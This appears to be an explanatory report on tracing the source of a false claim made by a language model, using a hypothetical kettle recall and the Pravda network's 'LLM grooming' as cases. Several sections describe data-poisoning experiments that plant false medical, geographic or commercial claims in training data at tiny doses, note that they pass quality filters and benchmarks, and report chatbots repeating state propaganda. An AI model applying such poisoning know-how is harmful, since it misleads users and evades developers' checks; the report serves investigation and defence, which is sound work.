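A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. To train one to recognise the source of an answer, researchers need examples where they already know the source. Tighidet, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, used prompts that contradicted the model's memory, so that the answer itself showed which source had won. Brink and colleagues object that this mixes up two things, where an answer came from and how the model resolves a conflict. They built a dataset called AttriWiki, in which each prompt makes only one source available:

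1. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o-mini choose up to three names from each passage.
2. They tested whether the target model could supply each name from memory, using a short dialogue, a direct question, and the passage cut off just before the name.
3. If any test succeeded, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to remember it. If all three failed, they left the name in, so the model had to read it, and deleted a different name so that a gap in the text wouldn't give the source away.
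4. They added an unfinished sentence that called for the name, let the model complete it, and recorded the hidden states.

For example, one passage describes the Battle of Evesham. It leaves out the name of the king at the time, Henry III, if the model can already supply it, and includes the name if the model can't.

The main probe blends the hidden states $h_\ell$ from all the layers and turns the result into a probability:

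$$\bar h = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(w^\top \bar h + b).$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ add up to 1 and set how much each layer counts. The probe learns them together with $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output $p$ is the estimated probability that the name came from the model's training rather than its input.

On new passages, the best probes reached a macro F1 of 0.95 to 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, somewhat better than the 0.5 or so expected from guessing. The wording provides some clues, since passages about little-known names contain more phrases like "born in", but it can't account for most of the probes' success.

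Brink and colleagues then applied the probe to other question sets without retraining it. In this table, "weights" means the model had to answer from its training.

| Test | Correct source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model could answer only with the passage | Context | 92% to 99.6% correct |
| Questions with no passage | Weights | 95.5% to 99.6% correct |
| Known facts with an unrelated passage | Weights | 92% correct |
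| An unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer | Weights | 72% correct |
| Known facts with a relevant passage | Not known | 87% classified as context |

The third row shows that the probe doesn't simply detect whether there is a passage. The fourth suggests that it partly detects whether the answer's words appear in the prompt, although Brink and colleagues didn't check that every passage was irrelevant. A more complex probe scored 54% on this test, little better than chance.

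The fifth row is the relevant one for an over-determined claim like the recall. Brink and colleagues interpret the 87% as a preference, meaning that models that could use either source mostly use the context. The result does show that the probe isn't merely detecting whether the model knows the fact. But the probe may also have responded to the answer's presence in the passage, as it seems to have done in the fourth test. Since the training examples never contain both sources, nobody has measured how accurate the probe is when both are present.

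The AttriWiki probe also did poorly on corporate facts, which is a problem for a company like Tarnwick. On a benchmark where prompts contradict the model's memory, it scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the probe that Tighidet and colleagues designed for such conflicts. But on corporate facts it scored only 0.37 for Mistral, 0.54 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen. The first two figures are imprecise because they come from 100 and 52 examples. A plausible cause of the weakness is that AttriWiki contains almost no facts about which company owns which product, and a question about who makes the T2 concerns a similar kind of fact.

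The probe also works best when the answer is a name. A claim such as "The recall followed a kitchen fire" has no single name to test, and Brink and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such claims poorly. Each model needs its own probe, which the developer may have to rebuild after an update. Building one costs a few dollars in fees and takes about ten hours on one GPU, but the evidence so far covers only models with seven or eight billion parameters.

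### When memory is rare

Even an accurate probe can mislead if few answers come from memory. Abbas and colleagues used their altered passages to estimate how often models answer from memory when the retrieved passages also contain the answer. They counted an answer as remembered if the model repeated the original value after they had changed it everywhere in the passages. The share of remembered answers ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

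Suppose that 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and that a probe is right 90% of the time about each kind of claim. It would correctly attribute 72 claims to memory, but it would also misattribute 92 of the other 920, so more than half of its "memory" results would be wrong. Such a result is therefore more credible if the model also makes the claim with search off.

The shares depend on how Abbas and colleagues changed the values. For Qwen2.5-7B, changing a year by two to five years gave a share of 4.6%, and changing it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. In some cases with the larger change, the model was probably just rejecting an implausible date.

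Abbas and colleagues also compared ten ways of detecting remembered answers. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen remembered claim above a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Checking whether the passages supported the claim did no better than guessing. The best methods compared the probability of the disputed word with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79.

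Abbas and colleagues concluded that even these methods measure what the model knew rather than what it used. This is a serious objection to any method that infers the source from signs of familiarity, though it may apply less to the AttriWiki probe, which usually classified known facts as context when the passage contained them. None of the ten methods read hidden states, so the comparison doesn't show whether a probe would have done better on the same claims.

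### Comparing hidden states with and without a document

Yu and colleagues look for the model's memory of a document in the way its hidden states change when the document enters the context. They call their method Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), after psychologists' term for telling what one has perceived from what one has imagined. It runs the same prompt with the document and without it, and calculates one number for each of 10 to 23 layers:

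$$\mathrm{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0},\, v_\ell \rangle.$$

Here $h_\ell^{c}$ is the last token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ with the document, and $h_\ell^{0}$ is the same state without it. The vector $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences vary most across 100 calibration examples. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how far the document moved the hidden state in that direction. A classifier then uses these measurements to predict whether the document was in the training data.

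Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Standard tests based on the probability the model assigns to the text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

Yu and colleagues make clear that CRM detects whether a document was probably in the training data, not whether memory produced a particular answer. A model can copy from a page in its context that was also in its training data, and it can repeat a rumour it learned from other sites even when the page in its context is new to it. If the article about the T2 got a high score, Tarnwick would have a reason to look for it in the training data, but the model might still have taken the claim about the recall from the copy in its context.

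### Is it detecting training data or dates?

CRM may not detect even this much. Yu and colleagues took their main examples from WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages. They say the "members", which should have been in the training data, date from before 20 March 2017, and the "non-members" from after 1 February 2018. A classifier might therefore separate the two groups by topic, without detecting any memory of them.

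Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that WikiMIA's members are easy to identify without a language model. They date the members before 2017 and the non-members after the start of 2023. A classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. The best published method that used a language model identified 43.2% at the same error rate. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) also found that membership tests on this kind of data distinguished text by time period.

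The non-members may have been in the training data too. All nine models came out in 2024, and Wikipedia is a common source of training text, so they had probably trained on many pages written after February 2018. If they had trained on both groups, the probability-based tests should have scored close to chance, as they did. Yu and colleagues instead take those scores to mean that signs of memorisation in token probabilities are weak in modern models. That is also possible, but their results don't rule out the simpler explanation.

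CRM also did well on BookMIA, a collection of book excerpts, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97. There, too, the groups differ in date, because the non-members are books first published in 2023 or later, and the word-counting classifier scored 0.91. CRM scored higher, 0.96 to 0.98, when the prompts asked questions about the excerpts. The higher score could be a sign of memory, but hidden states also contain much more information about a text's subject and style than word counts do.

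Yu and colleagues matched members with non-members on similar topics, which changed the AUC by less than 0.06, and varied the prompts, which made little difference. Shuffling the labels brought the AUC down to chance, as expected. None of these checks removes the difference in date between the two groups. Adding noise to certain layers also lowered the AUC, but this only shows that those layers carry whatever distinguishes the groups, which could still be the date.

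On a third benchmark, MIMIR, CRM fell to chance, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR's members and non-members coming from different collections, which confounds text type with membership. But that would normally make the groups easier to separate, and it conflicts with the paper that introduced MIMIR. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes drawing both groups from the same sources within the Pile, an open training collection, with members from its training portion and non-members from its test portion. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) also notes that random shuffling before the split avoids a large difference between the groups.

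CRM therefore succeeded where the groups differ in date and failed where they don't, as expected if it detects dates. However, its failure on MIMIR isn't strong evidence against it. Duan and colleagues built the benchmark mainly for the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile's training portion. The developers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen had no reason to leave out the Wikipedia articles in the Pile's test portion, so their models may have been trained on both groups. If so, no method could have told the groups apart.

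Membership tests also do poorly on MIMIR with the models it was designed for. Duan and colleagues tried five tests on Pythia, and none reached an AUC of 0.6 outside computer code. One reason is that unseen documents share a lot of text with seen ones. About a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia test articles also appeared in the training portion. A rumour copied across many sites poses the same problem, because a model may have learned it well from other copies without having seen the page in question.

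A fair test would apply CRM to Pythia, using MIMIR's random split, and compare it with a classifier that sees only the text. Until someone does this, a high CRM score is weak evidence that a page was in a model's training data.

### Asking the model where it got the claim

Many people would ask the chatbot where its claim came from, and the American activist Robby Starbuck relied on a chatbot's account of itself in a legal dispute. A source report is a model's own statement of where its answer came from. The model might produce one by rereading the retrieved page, by comparing its answer with what it knows, or by using information left over from the computation that produced the answer.

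In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by editing a model's cache. As a model processes a conversation, it stores two vectors in the cache, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and reuses them for later tokens instead of recomputing them. The vectors for a question also depend on the document that came before it. An experimenter can therefore change the stored vectors for the question and answer while leaving the text of both the same.

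The study used four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and 155 candidate facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. Each model received a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then labeled the source of its answer as "context" or "knowledge".

In one experiment, a document stated that the capital of France was Tokyo. The model answered Tokyo and, when asked, attributed the answer to the document. Afendulev and colleagues repeated this, but before asking about the source they deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with a sentence about another country. This never changed what the models said about their source, even though they could quote the replacement. Adding a supporting document after a model had answered from memory didn't change the source it reported either.

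Another experiment paired two runs in which the model gave the same answer, Paris. In one run, the document stated that Paris was the capital, and the model reported "context". In the other, the document was about snow, and the model reported "knowledge". The researchers copied the stored state of the question and answer from one run into the other without changing the document. Every eligible report changed to match the run that the copied state came from. Copying between runs of the same type changed no reports.

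A direction in the stored values also separated the two kinds of run. Shifting the values along it after the model had answered reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports in the two smaller models, whereas random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Applying the shift while the model was answering often changed the answer itself. When a document gave Tokyo as the answer and the models were told to follow it, shifting towards memory made them switch to the remembered answer in 71% and 51% of cases. Unlike an edit to the weights, the shift lasted for only one conversation.

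In this setting, the model's report of its source depends on a trace left by the earlier computation, so it isn't just a guess based on the text in its context when someone asks. That trace is related to how the model chooses between sources.

This doesn't make the reports reliable. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the answer and the original report were the expected ones, so they could attribute any change to their edits. The 100% figure is the share of those reports that followed the copied state, not the share that were true.

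The expected report may also be wrong. When the document states that Paris is the capital, "context" counts as the expected report, but the model had already learned this in training and may have answered from memory. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the trace records that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. If Tarnwick's false recall were in both the weights and a retrieved article, the model might report the article merely because it was there.

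The conversations were also short, and the models could choose only between "context" and "knowledge", so they could not report a guess. A chatbot may no longer have the retrieved page in its context when the customer asks about the source. If the system then recomputes the stored state without the page, the trace of reading it may be gone.

Models' reports of their sources can become less accurate over a longer conversation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open models on word pairs. The experimenters supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model made it up in others. The model then had to say where the word had come from. When the question followed immediately, the models recognised all the words they had made up. When it came after the whole list, they correctly identified the source of 66% of the supplied words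 and 48% of their own, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their stated confidence in these later answers didn't predict whether they were right.

Without feedback on their answers, the models attributed most of their own words to the experimenters. If chatbots have the same bias, they may tend to report that they retrieved a claim that came from their weights. But these were mostly older models, and remembering who supplied a word is a different task from telling whether a claim came from a web page or from training data.

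Tarnwick could test a model's source reports on cases where Tarnwick already knows the source. It could put a page about an invented K4 recall in the context and ask about the recall, which the model could only have learned about from that page. It could also ask for the capital of France with an unrelated page in the context, so that the model could only answer from memory. If the model reported the source correctly in nearly all such cases, its report about the T2 would deserve some weight, provided that the story was in either the training data or the retrieved text, but not both. If it were in both, Tarnwick would have no correct answer to compare the report with.

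## Tracing the claim to pretraining or fine-tuning

If the T2 recall keeps appearing in answers to open questions with search off, and appears much more often than a placebo does, the model probably learned it in training. Tarnwick would then want to know at which stage. A developer may pretrain a model on one collection of web text, continue on a newer or more selective collection, and then tune it to follow instructions. A retailer may fine-tune it again on its own documents. The claim could be in any of these datasets, which different companies may have chosen.

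### Vegetative electron microscopy

Outsiders can sometimes narrow down the source of a false claim by comparing older and newer models. In November 2022, a Russian chemist drew attention to the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. No such technique exists. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

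Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated errors. Digitising two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in another. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

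Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, as did the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In an example from GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The researchers then compared what was known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not* reports that they could reach this conclusion only because OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had named Common Crawl.

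GPT-3 had no web search, so the tests are good evidence that its weights favoured the phrase and that GPT-2's did not. The claim that GPT-3 learned the phrase from Common Crawl is an inference. GPT-3 is more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of their training data, so GPT-2 might have been trained on the phrase without retaining it. BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, so its failure to produce the phrase is less informative. GPT-3 was also trained on books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit, which are other possible sources. Even if the source was Common Crawl, the tests can't show whether the phrase came from the badly scanned papers or the Iranian ones.

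A model that completes a text wasn't necessarily trained on it, either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of models finishing passages by following a pattern. Given a list of dates ending in "Saturday, December 20 Sunday,", one model correctly continued with 21 December. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this work by finding 1,000 sequences that a model had memorised, many of them licences and other boilerplate, and deleting every exact copy from the training data of a new model. No simple pattern leads to "vegetative electron microscopy", but the snippets came from papers about vegetative cells and electron microscopes, and a model might have combined the two. A placebo phrase, such as "dormant electron microscopy" in a similar passage about dormant cells, would have tested this.

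It is also unclear how much language models contributed to the phrase's spread. GPT-3 can't have produced it in the papers from 2017 and 2019, because the model didn't exist yet. Retraction Watch's *Was nonsense ‘vegetative electron microscopy’ phrase a Farsi typo?* (2025) suggests the typo as an alternative to AI use. Most of the papers in an early search had authors from Iran, which fits the typo explanation, but those authors could also have used chatbots.

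### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the claim. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an OLMo answer with all of it. For the largest model they covered, that meant 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in three steps:

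1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing from one sentence into the next.
2. It keeps the stretches with the rarest combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many words they share with the question and answer.

This takes only about four and a half seconds for an average answer because the index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and the tool can find them much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

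The index covers data from pretraining, the more selective stage that often follows it (mid-training), and later tuning (post-training), so a match can show which stage contained the text. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a calculation in an OLMo answer appeared word for word in the post-training data.

Exact matching misses a rumour that people have retold in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name split a match into shorter pieces, which also occurred in many unrelated programs. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. A search for Tarnwick's recall should therefore use the model's own sentence and several short, distinctive combinations, such as "Tarnwick T2" and "T2 recall", because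 a phrase like "after a kitchen fire" would mostly find text about other companies' fires.

If the search finds a forum post about the T2, the model may still have learned the story from somewhere else. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret matching documents as causes of the answer. For most commercial models, Tarnwick could search only public archives, and a match there doesn't show that the post got through the developer's filters.

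### Estimating what one document contributed

The direct way to show that a document caused the claim is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every document is impossible, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result from the finished model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i.$$

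Here $f$ can be the log-probability of the claim, $\hat\theta$ the trained weights, $\hat\theta_{-i}$ the weights the model would have had without document $i$, and $N$ the number of documents. The gradient $g_i$ measures how small changes in each weight affect the model's error on document $i$, and $q$ measures how they affect the log-probability of the claim. The Hessian $H$ measures how quickly the error on the whole training set grows as the weights move away from their trained values. If the result is negative, removing document $i$ from the training data should make the claim less likely.

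For a model with eight billion weights, $H$ would have about 64 billion billion entries. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used a simpler approximation instead of calculating it in full. Their method, TrackStar, also compresses each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers, which it can reuse for later questions. They applied it to a model of this size and a training set of 365 million passages, which required access to the weights and the whole training set, and a calculation on every passage.

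Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar and an ordinary keyword search on more than 5,000 facts, such as which country a college is in. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. But one more training step on a passage chosen by TrackStar raised the finished model's probability of giving the right answer more than a step on one chosen by keyword search. Many of the influential passages didn't state the fact. They raised the answer's probability because they contained common names or examples of the same kind of relation.

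For Tarnwick, the most influential documents might therefore include genuine recall notices from other kettle makers. A model trained on many such notices may be more likely to say that a kettle caught fire, so the notices could be real causes of the claim without being the source of the rumour. Chang and colleagues found that the influential passages and the passages stating the fact overlapped more as models grew and were trained on more text, so this may be less of a problem for current commercial models.

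Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence estimates by retraining. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text with the evidence for certain facts removed. For the link between Paris and France, for example, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, as well as sentences that mentioned only one, unless that name was very common. They then examined the facts that only the model with the full text had learned. Among the ten sentences that an influence method ranked highest for each fact, only 19% contained both names, and 66% contained just one.

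The full model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that came up often enough in its training text. More surprisingly, the model retrained on filtered text lost only 261 of them. It may have gotten some of the others right by picking common answers, and the filter may have missed some sentences. Still, a model can apparently give a specific answer without having read a sentence that states it, so an investigator who finds no source for the T2 recall in the training data may not have missed anything.

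The formula also assumes that training continued until the weights reached a minimum of the error, but developers rarely train that long. Because the formula removes only one document at a time, it has the same problem with copies as removing retrieved pages one at a time. If 500 sites have copied the story about the T2, each copy would get a score near zero.

### Why membership tests are weak evidence

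Membership tests estimate whether a document was in a model's training data, usually from how predictable the document's text is to the model. They don't require access to the training data, which would be an advantage when investigating a commercial model. But earlier tests often did well only because the documents in the training data came from different years than the documents outside it. In two October 2026 studies that avoided this problem, the tests performed poorly.

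*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched documents that a model had and had not been trained on by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A classifier given only the text scored an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing, so the matching had worked. The best of 18 membership tests, which try to detect whether a document was in the training data, averaged 0.68. Scores were highest for mid-training data because that stage included curated mathematics problems, which were unusually easy to detect. A high score for a page is therefore not evidence that the model was trained on it at a particular stage.

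In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of a small OLMo model with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. They had sorted these documents into 7,814 matched pairs and randomly chosen one from each pair to include. This gave them a better point of comparison than any outside investigator could get, because the Allen Institute's original model was nearly identical but had not trained on the added documents.

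They then measured how much more probable each document was under the new model than under its twin. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, this test detected only 3.8% of the new documents that the model had seen once, and a refined version detected 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised these figures to 16.5% and 31.4%.

If half of the pages Tarnwick tests were in the training data, the test would catch only 3.8% of those pages, and about one in five of the pages it flagged would be a false alarm. Tarnwick would also have no twin to compare with, and without one, the tests that Banaei and colleagues tried did little better than guessing.

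They also found that training on some documents makes similar ones more predictable. Physics and computer science papers from the preprint server they used became more probable even when they hadn't been added to the training data, and adding them raised their probability further by a smaller amount. A model trained on many complaints about kettles might therefore assign a higher probability to a new complaint.

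Training on a text is easier to detect when the model has seen the text repeatedly or when many texts are tested together. The test detected most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training on a whole collection 80% of the time. If one spammer posted the same paragraph about the T2 on many sites, Tarnwick would have a better chance of detecting that the model was trained on it. But testing a collection requires similar posts that the model has definitely not seen, and Tarnwick probably couldn't find any.

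Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that these tests can't prove a model trained on a document. A convincing test needs a known rate of false alarms, and measuring that rate would require versions of the model that had not trained on the document, which outsiders don't have. One alternative is for a publisher to put a random string in a page in advance and check later whether the model assigns it a higher probability than random strings that nobody published. This method can't help with a rumour that somebody else has already posted.

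Even a perfect membership test couldn't show that the forum post was the reason the model repeated the story.

### Comparing checkpoints

Two checkpoints from the same model are much easier to compare than two separate models, because they differ only in the training between them. GPT-2 and GPT-3, for example, differed in size, training data and much else. Developers normally save many checkpoints, and the Allen Institute publishes some of OLMo's.

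A simple approach is to ask each checkpoint about Tarnwick and see when the recall first appears. But a model fresh from pretraining often doesn't answer questions. It may continue with more questions, as if it were completing a web page. The tester should therefore give every checkpoint the same unfinished text $x$, such as the first line of a news article about Tarnwick's kettles, and compare the probabilities of two continuations:

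$$R = \log p_\theta(\text{T2 recall} \mid x) - \log p_\theta(\text{placebo recall} \mid x).$$

The placebo should be about as long as the real claim, and averaging over several placebos is better than using one. *Layer of Truth* tracks a similar difference, between a true answer and a false one. A sudden rise in $R$ suggests that the model has learned something specific about the T2. The numbers below are invented.

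| Checkpoint | $R$ | Recall mentioned in answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1 | 0 of 20 |
| After continued pretraining on newer web pages | 2.4 | 1 of 20 |
| After instruction tuning | 2.3 | 9 of 20 |
| Deployed model, search off | 2.3 | 9 of 20 |

The T2 story was already 11 times as probable as the placebo after continued pretraining, and instruction tuning didn't increase this ratio. Recall became common with tuning because tuning made the model answer the question, so the answers alone can suggest that the story came from tuning. The developer should look for it in the newer web pages.

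If $R$ had risen only after instruction tuning, the tuning data would be the most likely source of the claim. If the recall had appeared only in the deployed product, the developer should check the product's standing instructions and saved notes before the weights.

Instruction tuning can also change how a model treats false information in the prompt. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) asked models questions they could answer correctly unaided, and added a paragraph supporting a wrong answer. The paragraph came either from the user or from the assistant, as if the model had written it earlier. All four untuned models were most easily misled when it came from the assistant, but after tuning, three of them were most easily misled when it came from the user.

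A leading question may therefore make a tuned model recall the claim more readily than its untuned version would, so the tester should compare checkpoints on open questions and unfinished articles instead.

Tuning can also hide a claim. Graf and colleagues planted a preference between companies in models and measured how much of it survived instruction tuning that didn't mention those companies. About 40% remained in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. But Banaei and colleagues found that 89% of the average effect of including a document remained after OLMo's full post-training. Banaei's group measured the probability of the original text, whereas Graf's measured which company a model favoured. Perhaps a tuned model can keep much of what it learned from a text while becoming less likely to act on it, though the two studies also used different models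 and training data.

A model can repeat a false claim more often after further training on data that never mentions it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught models false capitals for some countries, then trained them further on text that didn't mention those countries. The models gave the false capital in answer to 121 of 165 prompts before the further training and 146 after it. A developer who examined only the second stage would see false answers increase but find no false statements about those countries in the data.

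Changes between checkpoints can also be sudden. In *Layer of Truth*, a model's preference for the true answer often held steady for a long time and then quickly reversed. The documents just before the reversal may have mattered no more than earlier ones that had gradually weakened the preference. To find out, the developer could repeat the training from an earlier checkpoint without the suspected documents. This takes a lot of compute, but far less than training from scratch, and it directly tests whether those documents caused the reversal.

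### Planting false claims in training

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a false claim themselves, because they then know exactly what the model was trained on and when. *Layer of Truth* planted claims during continued training, as did Tian and Rizoiu, while Graf and colleagues planted theirs during pretraining. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, put medical falsehoods into the Pile.

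| Experiment | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Layer of Truth* | 10% of the statements about each fact were false | Models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time |
| *Layer of Truth* | 50% | 27–33% |
| *Layer of Truth* | 90% or 100% | More than 55% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 1,000 false statements per country | Models preferred the false capital in 96–100% of direct tests |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 100 misleading passages, 1.8% of the training text | 15 of 36 answers repeated the false story |
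| Alber and colleagues | 0.001% of the training tokens | Models became more likely to produce harmful medical errors |
| Graf and colleagues | 0.001% to 0.1% of the training tokens | Models favoured the promoted company, but tuning removed most of this in larger models |

The doses in the table aren't comparable. The 10% in *Layer of Truth* is the share of false statements in a training set that contained nothing except statements about a few dozen facts. For each false statement that the capital of France is Marseille, the model read nine that it is Paris. This is a reasonable model of a well-known fact, where true statements compete with the rumour. (The paper's abstract groups 50% with the higher doses and gives a figure of over 55% for all of them, but its detailed results put the 50% dose at about half that.)

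Tarnwick's position is worse in that few people write articles saying a product wasn't recalled, so nearly every statement about a T2 recall would be false, as in the 100% condition. But there would be very few of these false statements among trillions of training tokens, and the experiment doesn't show how many it would take to affect a model. It trained small models on its 52 selected facts for 12,000 steps, and shifts were visible after about 1,000.

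Alber and colleagues tested a much smaller proportion of false text. Their corrupted models also matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on benchmarks wouldn't have noticed the damage. According to the paper's supplement, depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common of the medical terms counted in the Pile, and the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. A few false documents would make up a larger share of the training text about a rare drug, or a small kettle maker, than of the text about depression. This may make obscure topics easier to corrupt, although *Layer of Truth* found larger shifts for common facts than for specialised ones.

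Graf and colleagues examined a pipeline whose filters removed most web pages with comments but didn't identify false claims. Pages with planted comments passed nearly as often as pages with ordinary ones. A developer therefore can't rule out pretraining as the source of a false claim just because the data went through a quality filter.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested their models with a guessing game. The model answered questions such as whether a country's capital was one of four given cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick the capital from eight cards. Although the models almost always preferred the false capital in direct tests, false choices in the game were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than in matched models trained on true statements. Some facts that passed the direct test still led to wrong choices in the game. A tester should therefore also give the model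 tasks in which the claim might matter, such as recommending a safe kettle.

The matched models are an important control because continued training can make a model worse at a task even if every statement in the training data is true. In one test, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.4 percentage points lower on a broad knowledge exam than it had before, but only 0.3 points lower than a model given the same training with the true capitals. The falsehoods therefore did not cause most of the loss. If a retailer's fine-tuned model starts making mistakes about kettles, the retailer should compare it with one fine-tuned on a corrected version of the same documents.

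For the bushfire experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts about the Australian fires of 2019–20. The posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, the arson story appeared in 15 of the models' 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after neutral training and three of 36 after training on corrected posts. The ten prompts (of 12) that didn't mention arson produced 13 of the 15 false answers.

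Only seven of those 15 answers gave 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" taught the false story even when they gave the correct number, 24, but passages that gave 183 and described charges rather than arrests never did.

A model may change the details of a claim it learned in training, which makes the source harder to find. If a model reports that Tarnwick recalled 6,000 kettles, the document it learned from may have said 4,000, and a search for 6,000 would miss it. The investigator should also search for the company and the recall without the number, and count an answer as a repeat of the rumour even when its details have changed.

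## A worked case: state propaganda in chatbot answers

The T2 recall is invented, but researchers have argued since early 2025 over a real case of the same kind, involving the Pravda network. The network's roughly 150 websites republish, in dozens of languages, stories from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

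Few people read these sites. One of the English ones averaged 955 visitors a month. Yet the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing so much material that large language models (LLMs) become more likely to repeat a story or a point of view.

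This could work through training, if the articles end up in the data that developers collect, or through search, if the articles crowd out better pages. Much of the later disagreement arises because people who use the term often don't specify which they mean.

### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The testers put each story to each chatbot as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 (about a third) repeated the false story, 217 debunked it, and 82 did neither.

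The date test alone can trace some of these answers. One chatbot was asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. It repeated the story and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article through search.

Most of the false answers are harder to trace. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those 56 debunked it, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no such link. The network also copies its stories from elsewhere. A chatbot could have retrieved the same story from a Russian broadcaster's website, or learned it in training from a page unrelated to Pravda. The audit therefore shows how often chatbots repeated stories that Pravda spread, but not how often they got them from Pravda.

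Two of the ten chatbots never cited sources, and each repeated at least one false story. If they had no web search, their answers would be the audit's best evidence about what models had learned in training. But NewsGuard didn't publish results for individual chatbots, so nobody else can check whether these two had web search.

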